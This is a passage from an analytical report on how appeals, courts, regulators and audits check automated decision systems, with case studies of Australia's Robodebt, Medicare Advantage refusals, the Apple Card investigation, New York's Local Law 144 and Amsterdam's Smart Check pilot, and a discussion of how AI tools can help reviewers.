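These impressions come from 17 people on the defence side, and Jin and Salehi warn against generalising from them to the whole country. Prosecutors and laboratories might describe the same cases differently. Still, a poor criminal defendant in America at least has a right to a lawyer. Someone rejected by a landlord's screening software usually has to find and pay for her own, so she is probably in a weaker position.

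### Courts, regulators and public auditors

A judge doesn't need to understand code if someone trustworthy can explain it. Courts can appoint a neutral expert, as the Vienna court did, and Lord Sales's algorithm commission would have given them a permanent supply of such experts. In *Bates*, both sides had well-funded experts and the judge had months to hear them. An ordinary benefits tribunal may have an hour or two for a case and no expert, which is enough to recalculate an award but hardly enough to investigate a suspected bug.

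Regulators have more time but often not enough staff. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people at data protection authorities in every member state for *GDPR in practice* (2024). Most reported too little money and too few people, and they had particular trouble hiring technical experts, who can earn more elsewhere. British public bodies also struggle to hire them. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half the digital and data jobs in civil service recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled the year before.

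New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The city's enforcement department looked at 32 companies and found one apparent breach. When the state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies for a December 2025 report, they found at least 17. Much of this work is checking what employers have published, so the gap can't all be due to a lack of machine learning skills, and some of it surely arose because the state auditors looked harder.

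Public auditors seem to be better prepared, at least in a few countries. The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint guide to auditing machine learning in 2020. They thought an auditor with a good general understanding of the technology could check an agency's documentation, but that testing a model required people who could read its code and run it. Each audit office therefore needs at least one data scientist, though most of its staff don't need to be data scientists.

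European law follows a similar progression. Article 74 of the AI Act gives market regulators access to the documentation and data behind a high-risk system. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies with the law, and only after testing and documentation have proved insufficient. Article 70 requires each country to give its authorities enough staff with a deep understanding of AI, but it can't ensure that qualified people will apply.

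### What AI tools can do for a reviewer

By late 2026, AI models can often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can read a large unfamiliar program, write a second version of it from a set of regulations, and sort through error logs and spreadsheets of past decisions. This makes all four questions easier to investigate, some more than others.

AI probably saves the most work when the question is whether a rule matches the law. Given BOSCO's design documents and the regulations, a current model could generate thousands of imaginary applicants and look for those the program wrongly refuses. It might find, for example, a widow with a certain income and status. Such a case is hard to find among thousands of combinations, but once the model has found it, a lawyer who can't program can check it against the regulation in a few minutes, without having to trust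 the model.

An AI search of error logs is also easy to check when it points to particular entries. In a case like Dalmellington, a tool could look for other transfers that a branch had recorded several times within a minute, and a person could then read the ones it found. A report that *no* other branch had the problem is much harder to check, since the tool may have missed entries that described it in different words. For fairness tests, AI can write the statistical code but can't supply the ethnicity of applicants who never gave it. When a model explains another model's output in fluent English, the explanation may be wrong in ways the reader can't notice.

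A cheaper review may still cost too much for a single claimant. Suppose a specialist charges £150 an hour and would need 80 hours to examine a benefits program, for a total of £12,000. If AI tools cut the work to eight hours, the review would cost £1,200, which is still almost as much as the £1,300 that the benefits office owed the mother of three. Shared among 200 claimants, it would cost £6 each. An advice charity could therefore sensibly pay for the review, even though it would not make sense for any one client to do so.

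The tools also help organisations. An agency can use them to test its own program before launch, which would benefit everyone. It can also use them to answer a request for information with 5,000 pages of plausible documents, although the claimant can now get those read more cheaply.

AI can't supply access to a system's code and records. Civio waited seven years for a judgment ordering the release of BOSCO's code, and reading the code faster with AI would not have shortened the wait. An AI tool might sometimes avoid the need for access by reconstructing a simple rule from enough letters or queries, but it could not have reconstructed Fujitsu's error log. If a court lets a claimant's expert see confidential code, its order may forbid sending the code to an outside company. The expert could then run an openly available model on a secure computer, but this is less convenient and may mean using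 a weaker model.

The tools also can't settle what the law requires. In the Universal Credit case about monthly wages, comparing the program with the regulations might have shown a perfect match, but the Court of Appeal still held the result irrational. An AI model might well produce an argument for that conclusion, perhaps a persuasive one, but somebody with legal authority has to accept it before the claimant gets any money.

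Evidence is also hard to provide, because courts generally want a witness the other side can question. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York estate case, a damages expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculations. He couldn't remember what he had asked it or explain how it reached its answer. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different figures. In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded evidence from a Stanford professor who was an expert on misinformation, because he had used a chatbot to help draft it and hadn't noticed that the chatbot had invented some of his references.

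Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the rules of evidence address whether anyone can test the result. In August 2025 a committee of the US federal courts published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to pass the same reliability test as an expert's opinion. That could be a serious obstacle for a claimant who can't afford an expert.

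An expert who uses AI can avoid the problem in *Weber* by having the AI produce a test that other people can repeat. She would give the court the applicant's file, the exact version of the program, the result, and the regulation that the result contradicts. The other side could then run the same file through the program, and she could answer questions about the test without having to explain how the AI found it.

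## What appeals and audits have achieved

An agency that loses an appeal can pay the claimant and go on using the same program, while people harmed by a program may receive no payment even after an auditor condemns it. Appeals and audits can be compared on whether anyone found the fault, whether the organisation stopped it, and whether the people affected got redress. The results are mixed across five well-documented cases.

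| Case | Did anyone find a fault? | Did it stop? | Did the people affected get redress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia (appeals) | Yes, in 2017 | Not until court cases in 2019 | People who won appeals did; most others waited until 2020 or later |
| Medicare Advantage, US (appeals) | Insurers reversed most refusals that people appealed, for reasons the figures don't give | Apparently not | Most people who appealed did, after a delay |
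| Apple Card, New York (audit) | No unlawful bias, but poor explanations | The bank changed its appeals policy | Two women got higher credit limits long before the audit ended |
| Local Law 144, New York City (audits) | Few employers published an audit | No evidence that it did | No |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam (audit) | Yes | Yes, after a three-month pilot | None reported |

### An error that needed no code to find

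From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The department divided a person's annual earnings, taken from tax records, equally among the year's 26 fortnights and compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they hadn't under-reported their income. If they couldn't, the department demanded money back.

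Averaging income works for someone who earns the same wage all year. It is particularly bad for students, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, because the Australian tax year doesn't match the academic year. Suppose a student earns nothing from July to December while she finishes her degree, and receives A$550 a fortnight in benefits. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays A$1,000 a fortnight. By the end of the tax year in June she has earned A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

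If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100, the department concludes that she should have received only A$350 a fortnight as a student. It demands A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

Her payslips would prove it, and a reviewer would need only the benefit rules and a calculator, not access to the software. But the payslips were hard to find because the department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed records from casual jobs they had left years before.

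In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the government's unlawful demands on about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

### Why the tribunal's rulings didn't stop it

Some people won merits appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In five decisions in 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney held that an average did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not support a debt. Other members later reached the same conclusion. The appellants got redress in their own cases, but the department continued to average other people's income for more than two years.

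One reason was that the tribunal heard these cases in private. They would have become public if the department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but it never did. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports a later royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the rulings. The rulings bound the department only in the cases they decided, so it could accept each defeat and keep the scheme.

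Another reason was that nobody responsible seems to have been looking for a pattern. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key decision. She testified that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee, or fewer than one a week. The staff had other work, but one person could have used a spreadsheet to count how often the tribunal rejected averaging.

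The government also had a strong financial motive to continue, because it expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the income matching that became Robodebt.

After heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, began a review of the whole scheme in January 2017. In April he concluded that it was consistent with the law. During the same few months, Carney was reaching the opposite conclusion from the evidence in individual files.

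The comparison with individual review is unfair to the Ombudsman. In 2014 government lawyers had warned that averaging might not comply with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. According to the royal commission, she did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting, and the government later sent it with the false explanation that the scheme had since changed. Carney didn't have to rely on the department's account of its legal advice, because he only had to ask whether it had evidence of a debt, and an average was not enough. A better-informed Ombudsman might well have agreed with him, and could have exposed the fault for everyone affected.

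### The 2019 test case and the class action

In February 2019, Victoria Legal Aid sought a public ruling on behalf of Madeleine Masterton. The department withdrew her debt before a judge could decide whether averaging was lawful, which helped her but left other people without a ruling to rely on.

The lawyers then brought a case for Deanna Amato. The department had taken her tax refund to pay a debt of more than A$2,000. It later obtained proper wage records, found that she owed almost nothing and returned the money, but this time the case continued. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. In November the government announced it would stop raising debts from averages alone. Later that month it agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid.

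The orders formally decided only Amato's case, and she needed no technical expert to win it. But the litigation forced the government to face a legal question it had avoided in the tribunal. *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025) argues that the threat of legal liability ended Robodebt after tribunal rulings, press reports, the Ombudsman's investigation and a Senate committee had failed to stop it.

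A class action, also launched in November 2019, dealt with the people who had never appealed. The government began refunds in 2020. It had repaid A$707.9 million by the time the parties settled, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The settlement legally bound the government to keep its promise to refund the rest and cancel the remaining debts. It also added A$112 million, including legal costs, for about 394,000 people. The judge approved A$8.4 million in costs, which left an average of about A$260 each, mostly in place of interest.

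About 254,000 of the 648,000 class members got no money from the settlement. Some 52,000 had paid nothing towards their invalid debts, which the government cancelled. The other 202,000 had received a notice or an invalid debt from Robodebt, but the department had then worked out what they owed from their payslips and bank statements. The judge thought this second group's claims would probably fail, because the fault in the system had not changed the amount they owed.

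He also saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Such evidence emerged in 2023, when the royal commission reported and published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two class members tried to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement with up to A$475 million in further compensation. An inquiry into the system had therefore made individual claims worth much more than in 2021.

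People have to register for the new money and can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that about 125,000 people registered. Even if all of them had invalid debts, that is fewer than three in ten of the 433,000. The refunds reached far more people because the government already had their records and could pay them without a claim. The scheme's administrators expect to finish the individual assessments in July 2028, eleven years after Carney's rulings.

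Robodebt shows that an agency can repeatedly lose the same argument and continue the practice. It doesn't show how often this happens, because few people would have heard of the case if the department had stopped using income averaging after Carney's first ruling. The royal commission wanted to make such rulings harder to ignore, and the Australian Government accepted all 56 of its recommendations, some only in principle.

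### Medicare Advantage and the people who don't appeal

The numbers from American health insurance are much larger but less informative about software. Medicare Advantage is a private alternative to the US government's own health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving expensive treatment. The latest figures are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

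Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the ones they reconsidered. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million refusals.

The people who appealed may have had stronger cases, so the 80.7 per cent reversal rate may not apply to the 3.6 million refusals that were not appealed. If it did, insurers would have wrongly refused another 2.9 million requests. Even if insurers would have reversed only one in ten, about 360,000 people would have gone without treatment they could have had, almost as many as won it by appealing.

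The trend over time gives some reason to think the true figure is higher. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 per cent, while the share of appeals that succeeded stayed above 80 per cent. If only people with unusually strong cases had been appealing in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and lowered the success rate noticeably. But the mix of treatments and insurers may also have changed.

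Differences between insurers also don't fit the idea that people appeal only the strongest cases. At Kaiser, people appealed just 1.6 per cent of refusals, and 51 per cent of those appeals succeeded, the lowest success rate among the large insurers. But Kaiser is unusual in generally running its own hospitals, so its refusals may be better founded, or its patients may settle disputes informally with their doctors.

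A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence the insurer had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In the government's own programme, which requires approval for far fewer services, only 28.7 per cent of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. Appeal success rates depend heavily on what people are asking for and how the first stage works.

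Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures also don't show what share of refusals came from software or from employees relying on its output. The 80.7 per cent therefore can't serve as an error rate for AI.

More than eight in ten appeals have succeeded every year since 2019, so insurers don't seem to have learned from the reversals to make better first decisions. If doctors are leaving out documents, a clearer form or a quick request for the missing page would prevent many refusals. If the criteria are too strict, insurers could relax them. Either way, correcting cases one at a time has left patients waiting for treatment that insurers eventually approve.

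### Apple Card: higher limits and no discrimination

On 7 November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple replied that his limit was also much higher than his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before appealing against their credit terms.

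The New York State Department of Financial Services took 16 months to investigate the Apple Card. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) covers nearly 400,000 New York applications made between the card's launch in August 2019 and the complaints. Investigators also read thousands of pages of records and interviewed people who had complained.

The regulator used regression analysis, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a result while holding the others constant. In effect, this compares women and men with similar credit scores, incomes and debts to check whether the bank treated them differently. The regulator concluded that applicants with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and found no violation of fair lending law. At the regulator's request, the bank also explained its decision for each person who had complained to the regulator. The reasons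 included missed payments and existing debt, and the decisions seemed consistent with the bank's policy.

An individual complaint could not have shown whether the credit limits were biased, because a husband and wife who share a bank account can have very different credit records, for instance if only his name is on the mortgage. Even when one spouse's limit is 20 times the other's, the difference is poor evidence of bias.

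But the result depends partly on the method. The lender that refused more people with short histories would also pass a regression that holds credit history constant, despite the gap between its two groups. Such a regression doesn't test whether women have shorter histories because couples put the mortgage in the husband's name. The New York State Department of Financial Services' account of its analysis gives no figure for the gap between women and men, before or after these adjustments, so readers can't judge how much the adjustments explained. The department itself warned that its finding did not mean access to credit was equal, and called for stronger laws on lending discrimination.

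Individual redress therefore did not depend on the audit's result. The two women got higher credit limits without anyone proving a fault, and the investigation later found no unlawful bias in the system. Their original limits may have been too low for some ordinary reason, which a second review corrected. Or the bank may have raised them to stop the bad publicity, in which case a customer without a famous husband would have been less likely to get an increase.

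Other customers got better explanations. US law required the bank to give reasons for refusing a card but not for setting a low limit. During the investigation, the bank and Apple published more about how they assessed applicants and started a programme to help some of those it refused improve their credit. More than 70,000 people enrolled, and nearly 5,000 had received a card by the time of the report. The programme is useful, but it helps people meet the bank's criteria and does not test whether those criteria are right.

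### Local Law 144: audits that few employers published

New York City tried to make audits routine with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. Candidates must get at least ten business days' notice, and fines start at $500 (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

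The published audits were hard to find. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer can decide that its recruiters give a tool's score too little weight for the law to apply, and it doesn't have to publish its reasoning. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer uses no such software, has decided that its software is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

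The city should have been able to find out, but the state comptroller's December 2025 audit concluded that its enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit found at least 17 apparent breaches among 32 companies, where the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists other failings: inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and little effort to look for breaches unless someone complained.

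Relying on complaints works particularly badly for this law, because employers that comply less are likely to get fewer of them. A rejected candidate who never received a notice probably doesn't know that software scored her, so she has no reason to complain that the audit is missing.

The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but might not change many hiring decisions. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but does not require any particular result. An employer could report that its tool selected women at half the rate of men and keep using it without breaching the law, though it might face a discrimination claim. The fines go to the city, and fining an employer for a late audit does not get rejected applicants an interview.

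The record is therefore mainly evidence of what happens when organisations decide for themselves whether they need an audit and the regulator seldom checks. It provides little evidence about whether bias audits can find faults.

### Smart Check: the city that stopped its own system

Amsterdam did much more than New York's law would have required. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could ask applicants for bank statements, call them in for a meeting or visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the existing investigations found nothing wrong, and the city hoped to conduct fewer and choose them better.

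The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The designers left out sex, nationality and age. This type of model is fairly easy to inspect, and the city gave journalists the code and several versions of the model when they asked.

The city still had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model on four measures:

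| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures. But when the model flagged someone, it was more likely to be wrong if the person was Dutch. An auditor who reported only that measure could have described the model as biased against Dutch people.

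Adjusting the model could not have made all four measures equal across groups. The share of a group that the model wrongly flags equals the last figure in the table multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate. Dividing the wrongly flagged share by the last figure shows that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40 per cent of the non-Dutch. As long as those shares differ, the last two measures can both be equal across groups only if the model never flags anyone wrongly. The shares came from past investigators' judgments, which may have been harsher on some groups.

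The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because that spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly. It tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, had experts check the ones it flagged, and kept the results from affecting the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people about 30 per cent more often than Dutch people, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones.

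The team also tested the caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing them. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much weight past cases had in its training, giving less to non-Western applicants with real errors and more to those without. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. An expert body might reasonably have approved the system at that point.

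In the summer of 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It had expected fewer investigations, but the model led to more, and these were hardly more likely to find a problem than the caseworkers' investigations had been. One likely cause was the training data, in which more than half of the cases had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations.

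The bias was harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Some of this may have been chance, because there were only 1,600 applications. If there were 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. If both rates were twice as high, the gap would be 2.1 standard errors. The project manager wanted another year of testing, which could have shown whether the differences were due to chance but would have exposed more applicants to needless investigations.

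In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research website run by the city, the pilot did well on its chosen measures but ended because of the city council's concerns. The journalists' account is more convincing because they published results from the pilot, though the city ran the calculations for them and could not reproduce all of its own figures. Political concerns clearly mattered too. A council representing benefit recipients had asked the city to abandon the experiment in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot began.

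The audit compares very well with the way Robodebt, another faulty system, was stopped. The pilot lasted about three months, and the city estimated that the project had cost some €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. But the audit missed a bias against parents, which the city had never checked for. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often and that the correction for nationality had made this worse.

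Stopping the model also sent applicants back to caseworkers whose choices the city's tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. The city promised a report on this bias, but the Pulitzer Center reported in 2025 that the city had postponed it several times. The audit protected future applicants from the software but did not help those whom caseworkers had already investigated without good reason.

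### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are famous because something went wrong or because somebody chose to publish a lot, so they can't show how often appeals or audits work. Suppose 100 benefit systems have a fault, and appeals lead agencies to fix 80 of them quietly while newspapers expose the other 20. Someone who reads only about those 20 could conclude that appeals achieve nothing beyond the individual case, despite the 80 fixes. But the newspapers would carry the same 20 stories if appeals had fixed no systems and the other 80 faults were still hidden.

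Audits have the same problem, because an audit that misses a fault normally looks like one that correctly found nothing. We know the Ombudsman was wrong about Robodebt because a royal commission later obtained the documents. Nobody has reopened the Apple Card investigation in that way. Amsterdam may also seem worse than other places because it looked harder for faults. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

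A fairer comparison would start with a list of systems, good and bad, and follow what happened to each. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had recorded 55 automated tools in public administration by 2025. It is now studying what information people need to challenge such systems in court. Its list includes only the tools it can discover, so the most secret ones are probably missing.

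For Medicare Advantage, the most important question is how many people who didn't appeal a refusal should have been treated. Independent doctors could answer it with a much simpler study, by reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen refusals that nobody had appealed. If they thought half were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The federal agency that runs Medicare is testing more detailed data collection in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. The new data should show which treatments insurers refuse most often, but it would still take a review like this to estimate how many unappealed refusals were wrong.
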